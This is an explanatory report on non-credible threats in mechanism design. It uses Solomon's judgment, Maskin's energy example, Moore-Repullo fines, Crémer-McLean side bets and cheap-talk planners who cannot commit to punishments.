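# Non-credible threats in mechanism design: how to deter false reports without punishments the designer would not carry out

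## What is a non-credible threat, and what has it to do with King Solomon?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-writer. The rule-writer, called the designer, wants an outcome that depends on facts she does not have, such as which bidder values a painting most. She cannot simply ask the people who have those facts and believe their answers, because they may lie to serve their own interests. She therefore tries to write rules that turn even self-interested answers into the outcome she wants.

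Many such rules threaten a punishment if the answers conflict. A threat is non-credible if the person who made it would prefer not to carry it out when the time comes. The best-known example is the judgment of Solomon, in which a king threatens to cut a baby in half to find out which of two women is its mother. He presumably did not want to kill the baby. Could he have learned the truth if both women had understood that? Game theory has a fairly definite answer, but explaining it requires a few definitions.

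### Mechanisms and the outcomes nobody reaches

The economist Eric Maskin gave an example in his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007). An energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. There are two possible *states*, where a state is the set of facts that the participants know and the designer does not. The consumers care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2, so they rank the energy sources differently in each state.

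| | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Worst | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants both consumers to get their first or second choice, which means oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A list of the outcomes wanted in each state is called a *social choice rule*. A *mechanism* is a set of rules meant to produce those outcomes. It specifies which messages each participant may send and which outcome follows each combination of messages.

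The obvious mechanism is to ask both consumers which state it is, supply oil if both say "state 1" and gas if both say "state 2", and toss a coin if they disagree. This fails because Alice prefers gas in both states and Bob prefers oil in both, so Alice always says "state 2" and Bob always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and supplies the wrong fuel half the time.

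Maskin's replacement mechanism differs only in what happens when the reports disagree. If Alice says "state 1" and Bob says "state 2", they get coal. If Alice says "state 2" and Bob says "state 1", they get nuclear power. Suppose the true state is 1 and both report it. Alice would still prefer gas, but if she alone says "state 2", they get nuclear power, which she ranks last. Bob would gain nothing by changing his report, since that would only replace oil with coal. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. In state 2 the roles swap. Bob would prefer oil, but if he alone says "state 1", they get nuclear power, which he now ranks last. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives the wanted outcome. Economists speak of *full implementation* when every equilibrium in every state gives a wanted outcome.

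Under these rules nobody ever burns coal or builds a reactor. Both are *off-path outcomes*, which the rules prescribe for messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Yet the mechanism depends on the threat of the reactor. If the rules went back to a coin toss in place of the reactor, Alice would again say "state 2" in state 1, because she prefers half a chance of gas to a certainty of oil. (The coal could revert to a coin toss without harm.) An unused punishment matters because a participant decides what to report by comparing what she gets with what she would get from a different report, and the outcome of that other report usually never happens. If Alice and Bob come to believe that the authority would toss a coin rather than build the reactor, they are back in the mechanism that fails, whatever the published rules are.

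The standard theory avoids this worry by assuming that the designer will follow her own rules. Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström (1997) point out in *The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player* that once she has written the rules, a machine could run them. They add that the very bad outcomes attached to unexpected messages are credible only if she can commit irrevocably to the rules and stop the participants from renegotiating afterwards.

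### Threats the threatener would rather not carry out

The modern account of such threats goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguishes two kinds of statement that people commonly call threats. Someone who threatens to fight if attacked, and who would fight anyway, is only telling the other side his incentives. But a driver who threatens to ram a car that does not give way, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents, would gain nothing by acting, either before or after the other side defies the threat. The threatener can still gain by *binding himself* to act, because he never has to carry out a threat that succeeds. He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on going through with it. Economists call this power to bind oneself in advance *commitment*.

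Schelling observes in a footnote that no threat is too large for deterrence, since a threat that works is never carried out, unless its size makes it hard to believe. Threatening to destroy a city over a misdemeanour would be excessive but harmless, unless the person threatened found it "too awful to be real" and ignored it. Classical implementation theory relies heavily on the idea that punishments can be as large as needed because they won't be carried out, and most of the trouble with those punishments is that they are hard to believe.

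For example, in a game with two moves, a supplier first delivers good or shoddy parts. The buyer sees which, and if the parts are shoddy, she can carry on or close the production line. Closing it would ruin the supplier but also hurt the buyer.

| Supplier delivers | Buyer's response | Supplier's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good parts | none needed | 2 | 5 |
| Shoddy parts | carries on | 4 | 3 |
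| Shoddy parts | closes the line | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the buyer announces that she will close the line after a shoddy delivery, and the supplier believes her. He delivers good parts, since 2 is better than 0. She has no reason to change her plan, because she never has to act on it. So this is a Nash equilibrium, and a good one for her. In another, he delivers shoddy parts and she carries on. Both fit the definition of Nash equilibrium, although the first depends on a plan she would drop if he delivered shoddy parts, because closing the line would give her 1 and carrying on would give her 3.

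In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test, which he later named *subgame perfect* equilibrium in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. A subgame starts at some decision in a game and includes everything after it. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a set of plans as subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the example, the buyer's decision after a shoddy delivery starts a subgame in which closing the line is a mistake, so only the equilibrium with shoddy parts passes the test. The test assumes that people reason ahead, but the tutorial notes that in practice they often play neither Nash nor subgame perfect equilibria.

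Solomon's position is harder than the buyer's, because he hears the reports without learning the facts. His decision does not start a subgame, since the women know something about the past that he does not. For cases like this, game theorists require *sequential rationality*, which means that at every point that play reaches, each player does what is best given his or her current beliefs. Baliga and colleagues apply this requirement to the planner as well. After the participants report, she forms a belief about the state and picks the outcome she likes best given that belief. A punishment that she would not choose under any belief therefore cannot serve as a threat.

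### The judgment as a mechanism

The story is in chapter 3 of the First Book of Kings. Two women who live in the same house give birth to sons three days apart. One baby dies in the night because his mother has lain on him. One woman says the other took her living son while she slept and left the dead baby in his place. Both claim the living child, and there is no witness. Solomon sends for a sword and orders his men to cut the child in two and give half to each woman. One woman begs him to spare the child and give it to the other. The other says, "Let it be neither mine nor thine, but divide it." Solomon gives the child to the woman who begged.

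Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, writes this out as a mechanism. There are two states, one for each possible mother, and the social choice rule gives the child to the true mother. Each woman names the mother. If both name the same woman, she gets the child, and if they disagree, the king cuts the child in two. When the true mother gave way, both reports named her rival, so the rival should have received the child under the announced rule. Solomon gave the child to the true mother instead. Serrano says he "cheated" by changing the rules in the middle of play.

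Illustrative payoffs show what Solomon gained by cheating and what he would have lost if he had been known for it. Suppose the true mother gets 10 if she keeps the child, 4 if the rival has it and −100 if the king cuts it in two. The rival gets 10 if she has the child and 0 otherwise. Each woman either claims the child or yields. If the king has no other basis for deciding, he draws lots, which is worth 7 on average to the mother and 5 to the rival. The table gives the mother's payoff first, under three beliefs the women might share about the king.

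| Mother | Rival | He is sure to cut if both claim | He favours whoever yields | He never cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claims | claims | −100, 0 | −100, 0 | 7, 5 |
| claims | yields | 10, 0 | 4, 10 | 10, 0 |
| yields | claims | 4, 10 | 10, 0 | 4, 10 |
| yields | yields | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |

In the first case, the king is sure to cut the child if both women claim it. The rival loses nothing by claiming, whatever the mother does, and gains if the mother yields. If the rival claims, the mother gets 4 by yielding and −100 by claiming, so she yields and the rival gets the child. The threat is credible, but it produces the wrong result. These payoffs also allow a second equilibrium, in which the mother claims and the rival gives up, but only because the rival gets 0 either way. Serrano instead assumes that the rival would rather see the child cut than see the mother have it, which eliminates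 the second equilibrium.

Next, suppose both women know that the king will give the child to whoever yields, as he did in the Bible. Yielding is now the better choice for each woman whatever the other does, so both yield, and each insists that the other is the mother. Artemov (2006) similarly concludes in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* that the king exploited the women's shortsightedness as well as their preferences. Friedman, in *Tactics To Reveal Truth*, also thinks the trick worked only because the second woman did not realize what the king was planning. Since all Israel heard of the judgment, the trick would be unlikely to work again.

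Finally, suppose everyone knows that Solomon will never cut the child. Claiming the child then carries no risk, so both women do it, and he must draw lots, knowing no more than he did at the start.

Suppose both women believe that, if they both claim the child, Solomon will cut it in two with probability *q* and otherwise draw lots. If the rival claims, the mother expects 7(1 − *q*) − 100*q* from claiming and 4 from yielding, so she yields once *q* exceeds 3/107, or about 3 per cent. If the mother claims, the rival expects 5(1 − *q*) from claiming and 0 from yielding, so she keeps claiming as long as *q* is below 1. Making the threat more credible can therefore lead the true mother to give up her claim while the rival keeps hers.

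Solomon could not solve the problem with a cleverer table of simultaneous reports. Suppose some mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the child to Ann when Ann is the mother, and the women send the same messages when the mother is really Beth. Ann still gets what she most wants. Beth could not improve on the outcome by changing her message when she was the impostor, so none of her other messages can give her any chance of the child. At best they leave the child with Ann, and at worst they lead to the sword, which Beth likes even less as the true mother. The old messages are therefore still an equilibrium, and the child goes to the wrong woman. Artemov states this as a failure of a general condition that Maskin had proved necessary for implementation in Nash equilibrium. Mechanisms that settle the dispute have to add something, such as payments or a third person who may receive the child.

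The rival's reply, "divide it", does not fit this account very well. The other woman had just offered her the child, and on the payoffs above she should have accepted. Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, take her words to mean that she did not care what happened to a child she could not have, and the zeros in the table follow that reading. Perhaps she was not calculating at all. Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, model that possibility with two claimants who, when they lie, follow a fixed procedure that the judge knows, and who do not consider each other's moves or how he will compare their statements. The judge can then sometimes tell which of them is lying, although a claimant who understood his method might defeat it.

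### Unwilling, unable, or undone by agreement

Gans and Holden call the threat to kill the child non-credible, meaning that no sane judge would carry it out. This is one of three reasons why an announced punishment may not happen.

The designer may be *unwilling* to carry out the punishment. Solomon has the sword and nobody is stopping him, but he can infer from two conflicting claims only that one of the women is lying, not which one, and the punishment would harm the child and the true mother as well as the liar. Whatever he then believes, he prefers some other outcome. Baliga and colleagues model this kind of planner, who chooses after hearing the reports.

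The designer may be unable to carry out a threat. A court may sincerely order a man who owns 50 to pay a fine of 1,000, but it cannot collect the full amount. Serrano notes that the design problem becomes harder when the set of possible outcomes depends on what the participants privately know, because the designer then cannot tell which of her own rules she could carry out.

The parties may also *undo the punishment by agreement*, which economists call renegotiation. With the payoffs above, the mother gets −100 and the rival 0 if the sword is used, but they get 4 and 10 if the rival keeps the child. Both would agree to stop the execution, and the mother's plea is in effect an offer of that deal. Schelling describes the same weakness in a commercial example. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.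 The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Renegotiation can happen even when there is no judge with wishes of his own, only a contract between the parties and a court that enforces whatever they last agreed.

Inability and unwillingness to punish need different remedies. A deposit paid in advance helps with a fine that the loser could not otherwise afford, but not with a punishment that both sides would pay to avoid. The rest of this report is mainly about unwillingness, which greater power does not fix. Solomon had the power to have the child killed, but presumably he did not want to.

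## Which standard mechanisms rely on punishments the designer would not want to impose?

Drastic outcomes that nobody expects to see, such as Solomon cutting the child in two, are a normal part of mechanism design theory. The mechanisms behind its best-known theorems give a whole estate to one person, cancel worthwhile sales or fine honest people, usually after reports that should never occur. Designers use such outcomes because getting rid of bad equilibria is much harder than creating a good one.

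### Breaking up a false consensus

When several people know the state, a designer can easily make honesty *an* equilibrium. With three or more people, she asks each for the state and ignores a single dissenter. Nobody gains by being the only liar, because one report can't change the outcome. With two people, she threatens both with the worst possible outcome if their reports differ.

But every other unanimous report is also an equilibrium. *The Theory of Implementation* (Corchón, 2007) gives the example of a firm that asks its workers whether they are fit, then assigns hard work to the fit and light work to the unfit. All the workers are fit, but they all say they are unfit. A single worker who told the truth would not change the outcome, so the lie is an equilibrium, and the workers prefer it to the truthful one.

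Full implementation rules this out, so the designer needs someone who gains by contradicting the others when they are lying but not when they are telling the truth. In Maskin's energy example, the prospect of the reactor keeps Alice honest in state 1 and also gives her a reason to expose a lie in state 2. If both consumers say "state 1" in state 2, they get oil, which Alice ranks last. She therefore says "state 2" and gets the reactor, which she ranks first.

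### Maskin monotonicity

Whether a suitable off-path outcome exists depends on how people's preferences change from one state to another. Write *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) for the set of outcomes that participant *i* likes no better than *a* in state θ. A social choice rule *F* satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if, for every outcome *a* and every pair of states θ and θ′:

> if *a* ∈ *F*(θ), and *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ) ⊆ *L*ᵢ(*a*, θ′) for every *i*, then *a* ∈ *F*(θ′).

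Suppose the designer wants *a* in one state, and in a second state *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking relative to any other outcome. Then she must also want *a* in the second state.

Maskin proved that no rule without this property can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium. Take an equilibrium that produces *a* in state θ. No participant can get an outcome he prefers to *a* by changing his message. If *a* has not fallen in anyone's ranking in state θ′, that is still true there. The same messages are therefore still an equilibrium and still produce *a*, so the rule must also allow *a* in θ′. The previous section used this argument to show that Solomon could not succeed with a cleverer table of simultaneous reports.

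Equivalently, if the designer wants *a* in θ but not in θ′, the condition guarantees that some participant likes some outcome *b* no better than *a* in θ but strictly better than *a* in θ′. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls this participant the "whistle-blower" and *b* the "test allocation". When the consumers falsely report state 1, Alice is the whistle-blower and the reactor is the test allocation.

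Many reasonable rules fail monotonicity. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of a town that may build a bridge. In one state, every household would pay up to 1 for it. In another, the first household would pay up to 100 and the rest are unchanged. The bridge costs less than the households would pay in total in the first state, so it is worth building in both. A designer might reasonably want the first household to contribute more in the second state. Monotonicity rules this out, because the bridge at the old contribution has only become more attractive to that household and nobody else's preferences have changed. The plurality and Borda voting rules also fail the condition when there are at least three candidates.

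### Three or more participants: the canonical mechanism

Maskin also proved a partial converse. With at least three participants, a rule can be fully implemented if it is monotonic and satisfies *no veto power*, which means that the designer wants any outcome that all participants, or all but one, rank first. The proof uses an all-purpose design called the *canonical mechanism*, which Maskin and Sjöström (2002) describe in *Implementation Theory*. Each of the *n* participants names a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to *n*. The outcome chosen depends on how far they agree.

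If they all name the same state and the same outcome, and the designer wants that outcome in that state, they get it.

If exactly one participant disagrees with the rest, he gets the outcome he names only if he would like it no better than the others' outcome were the others telling the truth. Otherwise the others' outcome stands. So no one can gain by objecting to an honest consensus. If the consensus is false and the designer does not want its outcome, monotonicity guarantees that there is a whistle-blower, who objects and names the test allocation.

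If there is any wider disagreement, one participant gets to choose any feasible outcome. The designer selects this participant by adding up the numbers and dividing by *n*. The remainder identifies the participant (a remainder of zero means participant *n*). Game theorists call this a *modulo game*.

Suppose three heirs are dividing an estate, and each wants as much of it as possible. They disagree completely, and they name the numbers 2, 3 and 3. The total is 8, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the second heir wins the whole estate. But the first heir could have won by saying 1 instead of 2, and the third by saying 1 instead of 3. Whatever the numbers are, each loser could have won with a different one. Complete disagreement is therefore not an equilibrium, at least if each heir settles on a definite number. Nor is an objection by one heir, since either of the others could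 turn it into a complete disagreement and win. In general, these disagreements can be equilibria only if all but one of the participants are already getting their favourite outcome, and the no-veto-power condition ensures that the designer wants that outcome.

The winner's prize thus makes disagreement unstable. The designer does not want one heir to take everything, but she offers this prize because a less attractive one might leave the heirs content with some disagreement that produces an unwanted outcome.

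Even in theory, the mechanism may award the prize in equilibrium. Maskin and Sjöström point out that their proof leaves out mixed strategies, where people choose messages at random, and that mixed equilibria of this mechanism can give unwanted outcomes. If each of the three heirs claims the whole estate and picks a number at random, each has a one in three chance of winning, whatever number he names. No heir can do better by changing his message, so this is an equilibrium, and it leaves two heirs with nothing.

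Maskin's repair uses another version of the contest, the *integer game*, in which participants may name any positive whole number and the highest wins. A person can then always outbid the others, even if the others choose at random from a limited range. But Corchón credits the economist Matthew Jackson with pointing out that, because there is no highest number, each number is worse than the next one up, so someone who refuses to play an inferior strategy has nothing left to play. Such mechanisms are meant to show which rules *can* be implemented. Maskin and Sjöström say that they are not meant to be realistic, and that one would look for much simpler ones in applications. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) reports that a later condition of Danilov's closes the gap between what Maskin proved necessary and what he proved sufficient for three or more participants.

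### Two participants: punishing both because one is lying

The canonical mechanism treats a lone objector differently from everyone else. This is impossible with two people because, if they disagree, either one could be the lone objector.

Suppose a buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but the court that enforces their contract does not. The good costs the seller nothing to make and has no other use. The parties want the buyer to pay the true value, which would leave him a net gain of 0. The court asks both for the value, and the buyer says 10 while the seller says 14.

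If the value is really 14, the buyer is lying and must get no more than the 0 he would get from honesty. If they simply trade at some price, that price must therefore be at least 14. If the value is really 10, the seller is lying and must get no more than 10, so the price must be at most 10. No price satisfies both conditions, so either the pair must lose money to an outsider or the good must, at least sometimes, go unsold.

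Maskin and Sjöström's general requirement is that, for any two states, some outcome would deter one participant from lying in the first and the other from lying in the second. Corchón makes this easy to satisfy by assuming a "universally worst outcome", which in an economy where people trade goods means that nobody consumes anything. Maskin and Sjöström's two-person mechanism for such an economy comes close to using this punishment. Each person reports a state and proposes a division of the goods. If the reports match and the division is one the designer wants, they get it. If they disagree only about one person's preferences, that person may take any bundle that is no better, under the preferences the other reported for him, than the one offered to him, and the other gets nothing. After any other disagreement, both get nothing.

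In the sale, the court could cancel the deal whenever the reports differ. It is then an equilibrium for both parties to report the truth, but it can also be an equilibrium for both to tell the same lie. If the good is worth 14 and both say 10, the buyer gains 4 and the seller gets 10. Either would get 0 by contradicting the other.

No other scheme of simultaneous reports would solve this, because the parties' rule is not monotonic. Suppose the buyer's value rises from 10 to 14. Buying at a price of 10 becomes better for him by 4. Any alternative gives him the good with some probability *x*, so it becomes better by 4*x*, which is at most 4. Buying at 10 therefore does not fall in his ranking, and the seller's ranking does not change because the seller cares only about money. A monotonic rule would have to set a price of 10 in both states. The parties want a different price when the value is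 14, so they need a mechanism with stages.

### Moore and Repullo's fines

Moore and Repullo follow a disputed report with a choice that reveals who was right. In the two-stage form that Maskin and Sjöström present, two participants report the state, and if they agree, they get the outcome the designer wants for that state. If they disagree, one of them chooses between two options. He would prefer one option if the first reported state were true and the other if the second were. He pays a fine whichever he picks. The other participant receives a bonus if the choice confirms his report and pays a fine if it does not.

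In the sale, only the buyer needs to report. If he says 14, he pays 14. If he says 10, he pays 10 unless the seller challenges him. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good at 12. If he accepts, the seller receives both the 12 and the fine. If he refuses, there is no sale, the seller also pays 9, and both fines go to an outsider. The values and the fine come from *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012), which takes its example from Hart and Moore. The paper sets the second price at 6 and lets a coin toss decide who gets the good after a refusal, but the logic is the same.

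| What happens | Buyer, if value is 14 | Buyer, if value is 10 | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 14 | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| Buyer reports 10, no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller challenges, buyer accepts | −7 | −11 | 21 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −9 | −9 | −9 |

We can solve such a game by starting from the last move. Suppose the good is worth 14 and the buyer has said 10. After a challenge, he loses the 9 whether or not he buys, so he accepts the offer to buy for 12 something worth 14. The seller foresees this and challenges, because challenging brings in 21 instead of 10. The buyer foresees the challenge and reports 14, which leaves him with 0 instead of −7.

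If the good is worth 10, the buyer would refuse to pay 12 for it after a challenge, since refusing leaves him with −9 and buying leaves him with −11. The seller would then get −9, so he does not challenge the report and takes 10. The buyer has no reason to report 14, which would cost him 4. Honest reporting is the only subgame perfect equilibrium in both states, and nobody pays a fine.

When the good is worth 14, the buyer could still report 10 and threaten to refuse any second offer. Subgame perfection rules out this threat, like the threat to close the production line in the previous section, because refusing would leave him 2 worse off than accepting.

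The theory does not apply the same test to the designer. If the seller wrongly challenges an honest buyer, the buyer refuses the second offer, which shows that he told the truth, because a liar would have accepted. The rules still take 9 each from the buyer and the seller and cancel a sale worth 10. A fair-minded judge would want at least to refund the buyer.

If buyers expected that refund, the mechanism would fail. A lying buyer could also refuse and would end up with 0 instead of −7. His refusal would cost the seller 9, so the seller would stop challenging, and the buyer could report 10 and keep his gain of 4. More generally, a liar can always respond to a challenge by refusing, as an honest buyer would. Because he values the good at least as highly as the honest buyer does, he never loses more than an honest buyer who refuses. To deter liars, the designer therefore has to be ready to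 punish people she knows to be honest.

Any fine above 2 would make lying unprofitable here, so it does not have to be as large as 9. But Moore and Repullo's mechanism has to work for any social choice rule with bounded payoffs, so they make the fines as large as necessary. With two participants, the planner collects both fines after a false challenge. With more than two, the fines can go to another participant, which keeps the money within the group but does not compensate the honest person who paid.

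In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues found in a laboratory experiment that buyers often lied because they feared that an honest report would be challenged.

The mechanism can also fail if the parties are slightly unsure of the facts. Aghion and colleagues (2012) suppose that each party sees an imperfect signal of the value, and that the buyer's is much more accurate. If buyers always report what they have seen, a seller who sees a high signal and hears a report of 10 will conclude that his own signal was wrong. He will expect the buyer to refuse a second offer, so he will not challenge. A buyer who has seen a high signal can therefore safely report 10, so buyers will not always be honest. More generally, under some technical conditions, if a mechanism with stages implements a rule that is not monotonic,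 some arbitrarily small doubt about the state is enough to give it an equilibrium with an unwanted outcome.

### Large side bets

Bidders in an auction usually know only their own values, but those values may be related. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller can often use this relation to earn as much as if she knew every bidder's willingness to pay. She does it with side bets on what the other bidders report. Suppose two bidders each have a high or a low value. A low-value bidder thinks the other is low with probability 51 per cent, and a high-value bidder puts it at 49 per cent. Anyone who reports a low value must take a bet that pays him 98 if the other also reports low and costs him 102 if the other reports high. An honest low-value bidder breaks even on average, while a high-value bidder who pretends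 to be low loses 4 on average. The bets must be larger when the values are more weakly related. If the probabilities were 80 and 20 per cent, stakes of about 1.3 and 5.3 would have the same effect. Once the bets have made honesty worthwhile, the seller can charge an entry fee that takes away the bidders' remaining gains. Honest bidders also face the large payments in this mechanism, since an honest low-value bidder loses 102 almost half the time. The seller is happy to collect, but the bidder may be unable to pay. Amarante (2003), in *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions*, credits Robert with showing that the result fails if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability, meaning a cap on what they can lose. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) adds budget constraints, collusion and competition to these reasons for failure.

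### The planner who tears up the rules

Maskin and Sjöström raise the credibility problem themselves. Suppose a planner who does not know the state uses the canonical mechanism to implement the outcomes she likes best in each state. In equilibrium she is willing to follow it, because she always gets one of her favourite outcomes. But suppose all the participants except one agree on a state, and the exception objects. She should infer that the true state is one in which he prefers his proposal to the consensus outcome. There may be no belief about those states under which his proposal is her own best choice, and in that case she would rather "tear up" the mechanism than follow it.

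The modulo game is worse because it may leave everyone except the winner with nothing, an outcome the planner may dislike whatever she believes about the state. Maskin and Sjöström conclude that implementation is very difficult for a planner who cannot commit to such threats. Baliga and colleagues model this kind of planner.

The energy authority would face the same temptation. Suppose it cares equally about the two consumers, and Alice reports state 2 while Bob reports state 1. Under the rules, it must build the reactor, which would give one consumer the best outcome and the other the worst in either state. Oil or gas would do no worse than the reactor if it was the wrong choice, and would give both consumers their second choice if it was the right one. The authority would therefore never build the reactor. If it assumed that Alice was correcting a false report by Bob, it would supply gas.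 But Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she would also report state 2 when the state was 1. If it assumed instead that Bob was correcting a false report by Alice, it would supply oil. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he would also report state 1 when the state was 2.

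## What can a designer achieve who always does what seems best after the reports?

The energy authority cannot deter Alice and Bob with a reactor it would never choose to build. It could instead stop publishing rules and decide after it hears the two reports. Baliga and colleagues study what a planner in this position can achieve.

Baliga and colleagues cite a result that gave some reason to hope this would be enough, the economist Gary Becker's "rotten kid" theorem. In it, a father who cares about everyone's welfare runs a family, and his selfish children end up serving the whole family's interest, although he never threatens anything he would not want to do. But Becker's father can see what his children do, whereas the planner cannot see the state.

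### A planner who has made no promises

Let *U*(*a*, θ) be the planner's payoff from outcome *a* in state θ. The social choice rule is now the list of her favourite outcomes in each state. She knows how likely each state is, and at least three agents know which one has occurred. They all report once, at the same time, and then she chooses an outcome. The reports don't directly affect anyone's payoff and commit nobody to anything, so economists call them *cheap talk*.

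This is a signalling game, meaning one in which informed players send messages and an uninformed player responds. The usual solution is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which here has three requirements:

1. In every state, each agent's message is his best one, given what the others say and how the planner will respond.
2. After messages that agents send in equilibrium, the planner works out which states they could have come from, keeps the original odds among those states, and picks her best outcome.
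3. After any other messages, her choice must be best for her under *some* belief about the state.

The third requirement removes the non-credible threats. It still leaves her a lot of freedom, because she may believe anything after a surprise.

That freedom makes honest reporting easy to sustain. If one agent contradicts the rest, the designer can believe the majority, so a single agent's lie does not change the outcome, just as under fixed rules.

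There is also a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the agents reveal nothing. Suppose they send the same message in every state. The planner learns nothing, so she picks the outcome that is best given the prior probabilities of the states. If she would treat any other message as equally uninformative, no agent can gain by sending one. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce an outcome she wants, so the babbling outcome would have to be right in every state. Baliga and colleagues conclude that she can implement only rules for which a single outcome is right in all states, and she needs no reports to do that.

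### When should she believe a surprising message?

Babbling equilibria require the listener to treat plain statements as meaningless, which is strange. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a firm that must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The table gives Sally's payoff first.

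| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low ability | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the firm ignores whatever Sally says, it expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it always gives her the undemanding one. Her report then has no effect, so she has no reason to make it informative. But if she said "my ability is high", the firm would have good reason to believe her, because she would want it to believe that only if it were true. If Sally instead got 2 from the demanding job even when her ability was low, she would claim high ability in either case, and the firm should ignore her.

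*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) turned this reasoning into a test for equilibria. The test assumes that the players share a language, so a listener understands an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it. *Perfect sequential equilibrium* (Grossman and Perry) had earlier proposed a related restriction on what players may believe after an unexpected move.

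Baliga and colleagues adapt the test to a planner who hears several people. An agent *objects* by sending a message that he never sends in the equilibrium, and that claims the state lies in some set *T*. Let *b* be the planner's best outcome if she believes him, and let *e*(θ) be what he would otherwise get in state θ. The objection is reliable if

> he strictly prefers *b* to *e*(θ) for every θ in *T*, and
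>
> he likes *b* no better than *e*(θ) for every θ outside *T* that the other agents' messages leave possible.

In words, the objector would gain from objecting in exactly the states he claims. An equilibrium survives only if nobody has a reliable objection to it. Truth-telling by three or more agents always survives, because the planner already learns the state from the others' reports and there is nothing left to object to. The hope is that someone will have a reliable objection to each bad equilibrium.

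Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found some support for the reasoning behind Farrell's original single-sender version. Their subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it passed the test. The credibility of the unused message also predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium.

The test requires a message that nobody was going to send. There is no such message if the agents babble by choosing at random among all the possible messages. Baliga and colleagues assume that the agents do not do this.

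### A rule that needs commitment

In the paper's first example, a planner divides two goods between two consumers, here called Carla and Dev. A third person, Eve, also knows the state but does not care how the goods are divided. The planner wants division 1 in state 1 and division 2 in state 2. The rankings below follow the same logic as the paper's diagram of the consumers' preferences.

| | Carla, state 1 | Dev, state 1 | Carla, state 2 | Dev, state 2 |
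|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | division 1 | division 2 | division 1 | division 2 |
| Second | compromise | compromise | compromise | compromise |
| Third | odd mix | division 1 | division 2 | odd mix |
| Worst | division 2 | odd mix | odd mix | division 1 |

Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the planner gets 10 from the right division, 0 from the wrong one, 7 from the compromise and 2 from the odd mix.

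If the designer can commit, the canonical mechanism implements her rule. Suppose everyone says "state 2" when the state is 1. The rules prescribe division 2, so Carla objects and gets the odd mix, which she prefers to division 2 only in state 1. If everyone says "state 1" when the state is 2, Dev objects and gets the odd mix, which Dev prefers to division 1 only in state 2.

Suppose the planner cannot commit, and all three say "state 2" whatever the state is. In equilibrium she knows they do this, so she learns nothing from their reports. She picks the compromise, since 7 is better than the 5 she would expect from either division. In state 1, Carla might object that the state really is 1 and the planner should choose division 1. But Carla also prefers division 1 to the compromise in state 2, so she would make the same objection there, and the planner has no reason to believe her. Dev does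 not want to persuade the planner that the state is 1. In state 2 the roles are reversed, and Dev's objection fails for the same reason.

Carla cannot ask for the odd mix either. It was useful under the fixed rules because Carla's wish for it was evidence about the state. A planner who is free to choose would never pick it, because the compromise is better for her whatever she believes. The planner might still get 10, since truth-telling remains an equilibrium, but she cannot rule out the equilibrium that gives her 7. For the same reason, Alice and Bob could not credibly tell the energy authority the state.

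The planner's exact preferences mattered here because they determined what she would choose when unsure. But in an economy with three people and four states, Baliga and colleagues construct a monotonic rule that a planner without commitment cannot implement under any preferences for which the rule lists her favourite outcomes.

### A rule that needs discretion

The paper's second example shows the opposite. It keeps the same planner but drops the odd mix and changes the consumers' rankings. Dev now ranks division 2 first, the compromise second and division 1 last in both states. Carla ranks division 1 first in both states, but her second choice is the compromise in state 1 and division 2 in state 2.

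This rule is not monotonic, because the planner stops wanting division 1 when the state changes from 1 to 2, even though it does not fall in anyone's ranking. So no fixed set of simultaneous reports can implement the rule.

A planner who is free to respond as she likes does better. If the agents say "state 1" in both states, she knows the reports carry no information and picks the compromise. In state 2, Carla can now object, "The state is 2, so choose division 2." Carla prefers division 2 to the compromise in state 2 but not in state 1, so the planner should believe her. The uninformative equilibrium therefore fails the test. In the only equilibria left, the reports reveal the state and the planner always picks the right division.

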